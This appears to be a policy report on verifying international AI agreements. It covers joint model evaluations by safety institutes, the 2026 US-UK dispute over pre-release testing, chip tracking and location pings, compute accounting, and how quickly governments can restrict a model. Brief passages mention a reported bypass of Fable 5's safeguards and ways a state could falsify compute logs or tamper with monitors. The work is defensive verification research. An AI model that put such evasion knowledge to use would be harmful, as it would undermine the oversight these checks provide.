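| February 2025 | Nine members in the language tests, without the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests involving five kinds of harm, in ten languages; a separate part on cybersecurity |
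| July 2025 | The same nine | Two models in each of two parts, all anonymised | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages; hacking |

The first exercise, a pilot, showed mainly that small changes in method could have a large effect on the results. The second shows most clearly why evaluators disagree. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave up to 699 prompts in each language to two models that anyone could download. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the member institutes then judged the answers in their own languages.

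In six of the ten languages, the human annotators and the automated judge disagreed on more than 5% of answers. The gap was largest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Typically, they disagreed about answers in which the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the annotator thought the detail amounted to encouragement.

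A gap this large is serious for a rule with a threshold. If an agreement required 80% of answers to be acceptable and all the disagreements in Telugu ran in the same direction, a model could score 90% with the automated judge and 75% with people. Countries that rely on one another's results would have to agree on the judge as well as the questions, and have people check a sample of the automated judge's decisions.

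Some disagreements came from law and culture. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, worked from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, so the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, but in Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. The same answer could be harmless in one member country and help break the law in another. Such differences matter much less for a treaty about weapons of mass destruction, because no government wants a model to help strangers make nerve agents.

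The exercise mainly tested the judging, and Vij and colleagues report much less about whether two laboratories get the same result. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different hosting arrangements to see whether that affected the outcome. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice and found the runs consistent enough, but the published figures for each language come from a single run.

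### Agents were harder to judge

The Network's third exercise tested AI agents. It aimed to improve the testing methods, not rank the models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the organisers applied lessons from the previous round and used two automated judges instead of one.

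The judges did worse than before. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that one disagreed with the human annotators about 23% of the time on average and the other about 28%. The two judges also differed noticeably from each other. For most languages, they were more lenient than the annotators because they missed inconsistencies in what the agent had done. An agent's record is long, and the agent can behave unsafely halfway through and still finish with a harmless result, so evaluators had to agree on how to mark the steps as well as the ending.

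The hacking part came closest to a real comparison of laboratories. Evaluators from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran two public sets of hacking tasks with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task. Each team then changed part of the setup. One model became less accurate when evaluators raised its *temperature*, a setting that makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes.

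Faults in the test computers may have mattered more. The agents ran into them on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks and runs into faults on 8 to 24 of those 60. If it would have solved all the affected tasks on a working machine, its score should have been 48 to 64% instead of 40%. With a limit of 50%, two honest laboratories could reach opposite verdicts because one had a less reliable test environment. This is the worst case, since UK AISI notes that the agents could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways.

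Few members ran the models in these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of all three. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests in the third. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles.

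In the Common Criteria, countries in this position are called *consuming* members, which accept certificates but can't issue any that others must accept. This is a reasonable way for a small country to take part, but the country can't easily check the results it accepts. The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member. Protection against harmful requests was also generally somewhat weaker outside English. Before Kenya relied on a British or Singaporean result, it would need to know that somebody had tested the model properly in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint exercise. This would also give more countries the skills to do a spot check.

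They found no later published exercise as of November 2026, 16 months after the third. The first three took place within eight months. Meanwhile, the Network has worked on written guidance, which AISI hopes will make members' evaluations easier to compare.

No member of the Network has to accept another's test results. The Network's announcements describe sharing methods and building scientific understanding, which are useful preparation for recognizing each other's results but do not commit members to doing so. Members also have not tried to rely on one another's results under release conditions. Every model the Network has named was already available to download, so evaluators had no launch date to meet or company secrets to protect.

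### When Washington asked to go first

In September 2026, two of the Network's founding members disagreed over access to unreleased models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

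The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since a government would want to patch its own networks first. But American agencies could patch their networks while the British tested the model, unless American officials thought AISI might leak it. The official also told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the Americans finished with Astra first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

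Anthropic seems to have gone along with the request. ITPro reported on 9 September that the company had kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and complying with the request would explain this better than the containment problems do. According to Stan, Anthropic announced that only certain US organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that, according to the Telegraph, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately and AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters also reported the reversal (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), but relied on the Telegraph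 and got no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The reversal is therefore less well established than the request, which two news organisations had confirmed with officials.

The two reports came out seventeen days apart, and AISI had gone even longer without testing Mythos 5.1. This delay matters because companies give outside testers little time before release. If a company allows one week and American agencies use all of it, AISI can't start until release day. AISI could go second and still test before release only if the company added a week for each government.

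Britain could not have accepted the American result either, because the US testing framework was still secret. A government can't recognise another's result without knowing what it tested and where it set the limit. AISI also had no right to see the model. A recognition agreement would need to guarantee in advance a minimum period of access to the model and require each government to share its methods with the other in confidence.

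### What two rivals could accept

If Washington hesitated to show new models to one of its closest allies, it is unlikely to accept a Chinese laboratory's test results, and China is unlikely to accept an American laboratory's. The two countries do, however, rely on each other's technical findings in some fields. In 2017 their aviation regulators agreed to make more use of each other's work when approving aircraft. But after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, two days before the American regulator did. The United States let it fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Recognizing each other's work was useful for routine approvals, but the regulators decided separately when the stakes were high, as they would be in every test of a frontier model.

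A and B should therefore look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the other side's laboratory. They could start by checking that their methods match, with both testing a model that anyone can download, using the same 1,000 questions and settings. If the model's true score is 40%, their results should rarely differ by more than four points by chance alone. A larger gap would mean that they are doing something differently, and they could find the difference without either exposing a secret model.

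American and Soviet scientists did something similar with nuclear explosions. In 1988, each country let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure a blast, to settle the measurement dispute that had held up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. They carried out both measurements within four months of signing the detailed agreement, and the treaty's new verification protocol followed in 1990. A and B could probably arrange a joint test of an open-weight model just as fast, since they wouldn't have to ship instruments to each other's test sites.

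Shared methods get rid of honest mistakes, but they don't stop A from lying about a model that B has never seen. It would help to have B's evaluators observe the tests in A's laboratory. They would bring 1,000 sealed questions, draw 200 at random on the day, and leave with the complete record of answers. A could not prepare the model for those particular questions. The observers would add almost no time if they already had visas and security clearance. But they would still be looking at A's screens, with no direct way to tell whether the machine behind them was running the declared model.

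The third possibility is for B to repeat part of the test. Suppose A reports a score of 40% on 1,000 questions, and B reruns 200 of them. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so B should compare the totals rather than look for single mismatches. If A's report is accurate, the two scores will usually be within about seven points of each other. B will notice a false report about 98% of the time if the true score is 55%, but only about one time in four if it is 45%. B can therefore catch a lie that hides a clearly dangerous model but will often miss a small understatement near the limit, which is a reason to set the limit somewhat lower than either side needs.

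How B can rerun tests depends on the type of model. With an open-weight model, B can rerun them at home once the developer publishes the weights. American evaluators at CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 without needing Beijing's help. China cannot do the same with closed American models, so it has more to gain from an agreement on access. The imbalance is smaller before release, when both sides would have to ask for access. They might then use a secure computer in a country that both can accept, perhaps Singapore, which has experience running joint tests. Chemical testing offers a loose precedent for involving third countries. China had not joined the OECD's scheme by 2025, but some Chinese laboratories had invited inspectors from European programmes so that foreign regulators would accept their data.

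Some results need less checking than this. If A's experts find a way past a model's safeguards, they can send B the prompt, and B can confirm it in minutes. But if they spend 120 hours and find nothing, B has to trust them about how hard they tried. B can also believe A more readily when A reports that one of its own companies' models is dangerous, since A gains little by making that up. So A and B could accept reports of dangerous models at once and reserve observers and repeat tests for models that pass.

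Under such an arrangement, A tests its company's model for 30 days with B's observers present for the main runs, and B repeats a sample over the next two days, so the whole check takes 32 days. If B instead waited for A to finish and then ran its own full test, the check would take 60 days, longer than the average gap between Opus models. B would still have to run its own expert probing for the most dangerous abilities, because a two-day sample of questions can't replace it. Governments that have accepted one another's security certificates since 1998 make much the same exception.

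## Monitoring chips and the computation they do

B can watch the tests in A's laboratory, rerun part of them, and still learn nothing about a model that A never declared. To find such a model, B has to know what A's computers are doing. This kind of checking could be independent of the release cycle, because computers change more slowly than the models they run. If a new Opus model comes out every 57 days, about 25 are released during the four years that a chip might stay in service. A meter on the chip's power cable can also run continuously, so the timing of a launch matters much less.

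B would have to count A's chips, confirm where they are, visit the data centres, and find out what A uses the chips for. Trade officials and arms inspectors already do versions of the first three tasks. Working out what a chip is computing is newer and much harder.

### Counting from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the longer study behind MIRI's summary, recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. These may be hard to spot, and several small ones can work together as one. But few firms make advanced chips, so a Verifier can begin counting them at the factory.

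B calculates how many chips A should have by taking the number A had at the first inspection, adding those it has since made or imported, and subtracting those it has exported or scrapped. Inspectors should find that number in A's declared data centres.

Even a small gap between the records and the declaration could hide a large training run. Suppose the records imply that A has 2,040,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, but A declares only 2,000,000 (invented figures). At 10^15 operations a second each, the 40,000 undeclared chips could carry out a training run of 10^27 operations in 289 days, or post-training with a tenth of that compute in 29 days. Ordinary breakdowns also complicate the count. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) in which about 0.45%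 needed replacing each year. At that rate, a country with two million chips would replace about 9,000 a year, and B would want to see the failed chips.

Chips also pass through many hands. Nvidia sells some directly to customers and others through server makers such as Dell or a few big distributors, who sell to many scattered resellers. Tracing every chip isn't feasible, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents. It would work better with a central register of serial numbers and owners, which they also propose.

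Their subject is American export controls, which are meant to keep US companies' best chips out of China. A treaty between countries A and B would need a broader count, because B would also want to know about chips that never left A, including any that A designed and made itself. An exporter's records don't cover those, so B's inspectors would need access to A's factories.

### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

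Once B has a list of chips, it can ask each one to reply to a message. A *landmark*, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark times the round trip.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 300*t* kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China, which is farther away.

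The true distance is usually shorter than the limit because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, provided the right chip sent it. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or just that the network is busy, so B should treat it as a reason to look more closely.

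Several landmarks can narrow the location further, because the chip must lie within the distance limit set by each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes a statistical method that uses past measurements from each landmark to find the location that best fits all the delays.

 

That 2025 paper takes such estimates from research on locating ordinary internet devices. They can be more precise than the speed-of-light limit, but unlike that limit, they depend on the network behaving as it did before.

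CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the most feasible way to locate chips is a centralised system of such signals, backed by physical inspections, but warns of significant shortcomings. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but B couldn't use it to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait, or to identify the building a chip is in.

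The check is fast and fairly cheap. If 100,000 chips each replied once an hour, the landmarks would handle about 28 replies a second. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. For 100,000 chips, the yearly cost would be $25 to $125 per chip, compared with a purchase price of around $30,000. The method can't check chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply.

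### Making sure the right chip replied

A fast reply is useless if it came from a different device. The usual safeguard is a secret key inside the chip, but current chips aren't built to protect their keys from an attacker who has good equipment and physical possession of the chip, as a state would.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. In their test, many parts of a GPU repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it serves as a fingerprint. The landmark sends a new random number each time, which changes the race, so an old answer can't be reused. The manufacturer would record each chip's answers to a set of these numbers before selling it.

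The fingerprinting test was run 480 times on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, although with so few chips the true figure could be as low as 98.5%. It is still unclear whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or heats up, or whether somebody could calculate the right answer without the chip.

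Timing is another difficulty. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the signal's journey. If the run time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by 4,350 kilometres. Keeping the uncertainty below 150 kilometres would require predicting the run time to within about 0.03%. The fingerprint may therefore become a good proof of identity well before it is useful for measuring distance.

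### Sending someone to look

An inspector can't see the room a chip is in by pinging it. Avellar and Grunewald compare pinging with other ways of confirming a chip's location, all of which they think the United States could introduce within about a year.

| Method | What happens | Effectiveness, as they rate it | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records | Auditors trace a sample of chips on paper | Low | Low |
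| Video inspection | Fixed cameras, or staff who carry a camera where the auditor directs | Medium | Moderate |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors check serial numbers in the data centre | High | High |
| Random returns | The owner sends in particular chips at short notice | High | Moderate |
| Signal delay | Landmarks time the chip's replies | High | Low |

Inspectors need to check more than labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China and deceive inspectors about what was on site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff who meet them and test that the machines work. Inspectors can also use a switched-on chip's key to verify its identity, which is better evidence than a label.

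Random returns are the most unusual idea in the table. A government picks serial numbers at random, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Suppose 5% of the chips on A's list are no longer where A says. If B asks for 60 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% are missing, B has to ask for 300 for the same chance. Both numbers are far smaller than the 9,000 chips that would fail in a year anyway. But CSET ranks inspection by mail below pings and visits, and between rivals it would be awkward for A to send its best chips to B's embassy, where B could study them.

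Even a perfect inspection of declared sites can miss an important undeclared one. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear abilities. The same approach to AI means comparing the chip count with electricity use, satellite images and former employees' accounts.

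### The first location rules

Location checks have moved from proposal to use faster than other kinds of compute monitoring. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use the tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). By then the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, uses the tool's records in its audits. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

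American legislators want to go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to fit advanced chips with some means of detecting whether they have gone to a forbidden country. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account credible.

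The committee's version gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Pings are only one of several methods the Secretary could choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a year is too long and that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. In November, members of Congress were negotiating whether to add the bill to the annual defence act. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement could arrive as late as December 2027, about 31 months after the bill's introduction, and companies would release many models in the meantime.

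A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer can rent computing power from another continent. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to close this gap, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors also examine how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. A and B would need records of both chip locations and the capacity provided to each customer. Otherwise, A's companies could train a model on rented chips abroad, and location checks would not detect it.

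These rules serve only the United States. Nvidia runs the tool and an American agency gets the records, so a rival would have no reason to trust the system. The rules also don't cover chips inside the United States. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest within the industry. Under a treaty, each country could instead run its own landmarks from its embassy and consulates in the other. Each side would then time replies on equipment it controls, though it would still rely on the other side's chips giving their true identities.

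### Accounting for every chip-hour

B can know where a chip is without knowing whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which a data centre logs everything its chips do, B checks that the log is accurate, and the two sides then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

Smaller violations are harder to rule out. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 28 million chip-hours, so B can rule it out for that month by accounting for a little over 61% of the total. A run of 10^24 operations, the cap in MIRI's draft agreement, needs 278,000 chip-hours, so B has to account for more than 99.6%. The required share is higher if a company can spread a run over several months, because small amounts of unexplained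 time add up.

A low cap therefore requires nearly perfect records, but real data centres have idle chips, crashed jobs and maintenance. Some of the unexplained time would have innocent causes, and B could not easily tell which.

### Re-running a sample

A log is useful only if B can catch a false entry. Suppose A's company logs 30,000 jobs but falsifies the entries for 300 that were part of a forbidden training run. The company first gives B a cryptographic commitment to the log. B then picks 1% of the jobs at random and reruns them, with the declared code and data, on hardware that both sides trust. If an entry is false, the results won't match.

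Each forbidden job has a 99% chance of not being selected. The chance that none of the 300 is selected is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so B finds at least one about 95% of the time, assuming every re-run is conclusive. If a re-run exposes a false entry only half the time, perhaps because honest runs also differ slightly when repeated, B's chance falls to 78%.

How the company divides its log matters just as much. If the company recorded a forbidden 12-day post-training run as 12 day-long jobs, B would miss it 89% of the time with a 1% sample. If the company had to record every hour as a separate job, the run would take up 288 entries and B would catch it about 94% of the time. B re-runs the same amount of computation in both cases, but hourly entries require the company to save a copy of the model every hour so that B can start from the right point.

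Shorter jobs also give B faster answers. If the run used 100,000 chips, repeating one hour of it on 2,000 trusted chips would take 50 hours. Repeating a full day would take 50 days, by which time the company could have released the model. With hourly jobs, B would wait about 100 hours on average before its sample included part of the forbidden run, then about three more days for the queue and the re-run. B would therefore find out about a week after the run began, which is soon enough to interrupt a 12-day run and very early in a 116-day run.

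The trusted hardware is the weak point, because A's company would have to send its code, its data and copies of an unreleased model to a data centre that B also has some control over. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues' scheme depends on it: the two states would build a data centre that both can inspect and that reveals only the result of each calculation. The scheme also puts simple verification hardware inside the ordinary data centres, so that B knows the log covers what the chips did.

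### Recognising training from outside

B could also look for signs of training without seeing the code, because the pattern of current a GPU draws depends on what it is computing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current sensor on a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, *inference* (running a finished model to answer requests) and everything else with 97% accuracy.

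The classifier was tested on models it had not seen before. A Verifier would need it to work on such models if companies release a new one every week. The most recognisable part of training was when the chip updates the model's weights. Training a new model still requires this step, so the method might keep working across many releases. But all the traces came from one kind of GPU, and the classifier would probably need new traces for each generation of chips.

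A classifier with 97% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms if few of a data centre's chips are secretly used for training. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are, and that the classifier misclassifies 3% of the chips in each group. It flags 970 chips that are training and 2,970 that aren't, so only about one alarm in four is real. B could look for large groups of flagged chips working in step, since a big training run uses thousands together for weeks.

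A single meter on the main power supply would be less intrusive than one on every chip. Training repeats the same step, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts, and considers other loads that can resemble training. Its power traces come from a mathematical model, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead checks a job declared in the log against the current the GPU draws.

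Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that classifying computing work from its power use would be difficult against a state that wanted to hide something. Laboratory results since then are encouraging for honest operators, but they don't settle whether the method would work against such a state. It would help if one state let another state's experts see some real jobs for a short time. The experts could then learn what permitted work looks like in that data centre and notice departures from it.

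Limiting network traffic creates a firmer barrier, because B can enforce a limit as well as measure the traffic. When groups of chips train a model together, they have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, one full exchange is a terabyte. Answering questions in text requires far less traffic. A group of chips producing 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, sends about three megabits a second. If inspectors limited each group's outside connection to ten megabits a second, the group could still serve text comfortably, but a single full exchange would take more than nine days.

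Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising. Their example uses groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. B's inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, which protects A's secrets. The speed limit on outside connections would have to be higher for services that produce video. B would also have to revisit the limit over time, because researchers are finding ways to train with less communication.

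### How soon the methods could be ready

Estimates differ mostly because they describe different jobs.

| Job | Readiness | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Almost immediately | MIRI |
| Tracing and locating exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Designing and testing a secure monitor to add to existing chips | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
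| Verifying rules on data-centre computation | Not today; yes after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | Not today; perhaps after five years | Harack and colleagues |
| Verifying detailed rules on AI weapons | Very limited today; limited after five years | Harack and colleagues |

The secure monitor is a small processor attached to an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. It would need protection against tampering, but MIRI thinks it could be easier to build than an AI chip because it does much less. After a design has been tested, somebody still has to make hundreds of thousands of copies and install them in data centres that companies are reluctant to switch off.

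Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used, but that visits can often substitute for missing technology. So A and B could start with inspectors and cameras and add instruments later. The prototypes from 2026 show that much work remains. Nvidia's location tool covers 100,000 GPUs, but the fingerprint test used only 24 GPUs and the power test used one.

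Once built, the system would still need some revision, because each new chip may need a new fingerprint, a new set of power traces or a redesigned monitor. Verifiers would have a good deal of warning, since a chip factory can't change its product in the last three days before launch as a software company can.

### What the compute record leaves out

MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Suppose B's instruments show that 100,000 of A's chips worked together for 116 days. B can conclude that somebody carried out a training run of up to 10^27 operations, but it can't tell whether the run produced a language model or a video generator, or whether it failed. If the result was a language model, B still doesn't know what data went into it, whether it can help design a pathogen, or whether its safeguards work, all of which can differ between models trained with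 the same compute.

As algorithms improve, smaller runs start to matter, so B has to watch more data centres, including smaller ones. MIRI notes that most ordinary processors and gaming chips are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will have to revisit the definition of an AI chip.

Spreading the work over many sites has a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart worry about collections of data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each, which might carry out a large run together. One such site alone would need more than six years for a run of 10^27 operations, but under two and a half days for one of 10^24. B can therefore concentrate on large sites and the connections between smaller ones if the cap is high, but has to consider each small site too if the cap is low, because one could exceed it alone.

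Post-training is even harder to identify in a compute record, because a run that adds a forbidden ability may look like a routine update. Even if B can tell from its instruments that the run is training, only the data and the finished model show its purpose. Re-running a sample could help by giving B the declared data to examine, but somebody would have to judge whether that data was dangerous.

The Prover may also tamper with the equipment. A state has its own laboratories, owns the buildings and has plenty of time between inspections. Seals, cameras and random inspections make tampering riskier. Combining methods also helps, because it is harder to falsify the chip count, the power record and the log consistently than to falsify one of them. Scher and Thiergart still think most technical methods are hard to secure against a state. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the coming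 years, even under their pessimistic assumptions, which include rapid progress in algorithms.

For a large declared data centre, the compute record could still save evaluators much time. If B learned of a 116-day run a week after it began, it would have more than 15 weeks to arrange access, find experts and write new questions before the model was finished.

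## Acting on a finding and slowing releases

Even if evaluators finish a test quickly, governments may act on the result too late. Suppose evaluators start testing a model in A on the day it comes out and need 21 days to find that it is dangerous. If the two governments then take 90 days to restrict it, the model stays unrestricted for 111 days. Shortening the test to seven days would reduce that to 97 days, while shortening the governments' decision to ten days would reduce it to 31.

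Arms control has a poor record of acting on findings. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, but the UN Security Council didn't impose its first sanctions until December 2006. The United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and left the treaty five years later, with the disputed missiles still in place. Both delays came after the finding, so faster inspections would not have shortened them.

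### From a bad result to a restriction

A and B could set a time limit for each step before they need it. For a model that a company runs on its own servers, the limits might look like this (the figures are only a suggestion):

| Step | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | A second team repeats the result | 3 days |
| Notify | Evaluators send the evidence to the company and both governments | 1 day |
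| Reply | The company disputes the finding or proposes a fix | 3 days |
| Decide | A named official in A chooses a remedy | 2 days |
| Restrict | The company applies it | 1 day |

Confirming a finding with a second test can remove most false alarms, though officials in a hurry will want to skip it. Suppose one frontier model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones, so about two in three alarms are false. If a second team with a separate, equally good test has to agree, about four dangerous models and one safe one remain flagged. The second test also misses a tenth of the dangerous models that the first one caught, so officials should see the evidence even when the teams disagree.

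The notice to B could go through the planned US-China incident channel. The company's reply matters because its engineers may know something the evaluators don't, such as a fault in how the evaluators connected the model. The countdown should continue if the company asks for more time.

B can block the model at home or stop keeping its own side of the agreement, but only A can order a company in A to switch the model off. The most important rule is therefore the one that decides what happens if A's official does nothing. If the model stays available, A can protect its company by stalling. A temporary restriction that takes effect at the deadline would prevent this, because A would have to defend the model openly to get the restriction lifted.

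A company can respond to a finding without shutting the model down. It can add a filter, send risky requests to an older model, or limit access to customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A and B could tie each remedy to a score. None of this works once a model's weights are public, so for open-weight models every step has to come before publication.

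### Three days to shut down Fable 5

The US government acted much faster than this timetable in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards, and officials learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those it employed. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

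The government saved time by giving hardly any reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could show how to exploit the one flaw for which Fable had written an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test. If the result is right, a day or two of checking would have shown that the bypass gave attackers very little.

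Officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. One cited the company's "recklessness" in its response to the concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government had no option between a request and an emergency order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for assessing such risks and proportionate remedies.

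Restoring access took 19 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, said the shutdown hurt the people defending computer networks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A treaty would need a deadline for reviewing a restriction as well as for imposing one.

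### Who can block a model now

| Place | Who can act | Power over a release | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department | Can demand a licence before foreigners get access | Hours |
| European Union | European Commission | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Normally at least 10 working days for the company's reply; less if urgent |
| United Kingdom | No body with a general power | AISI can only test and advise | No set time |
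| China | Cyberspace Administration | Must register many public AI services before launch; can order suspension | Often months to register |

The American power can be used quickly, but its legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department had never treated access to a model as an export. In three earlier opinions, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received neither the technology nor the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible.

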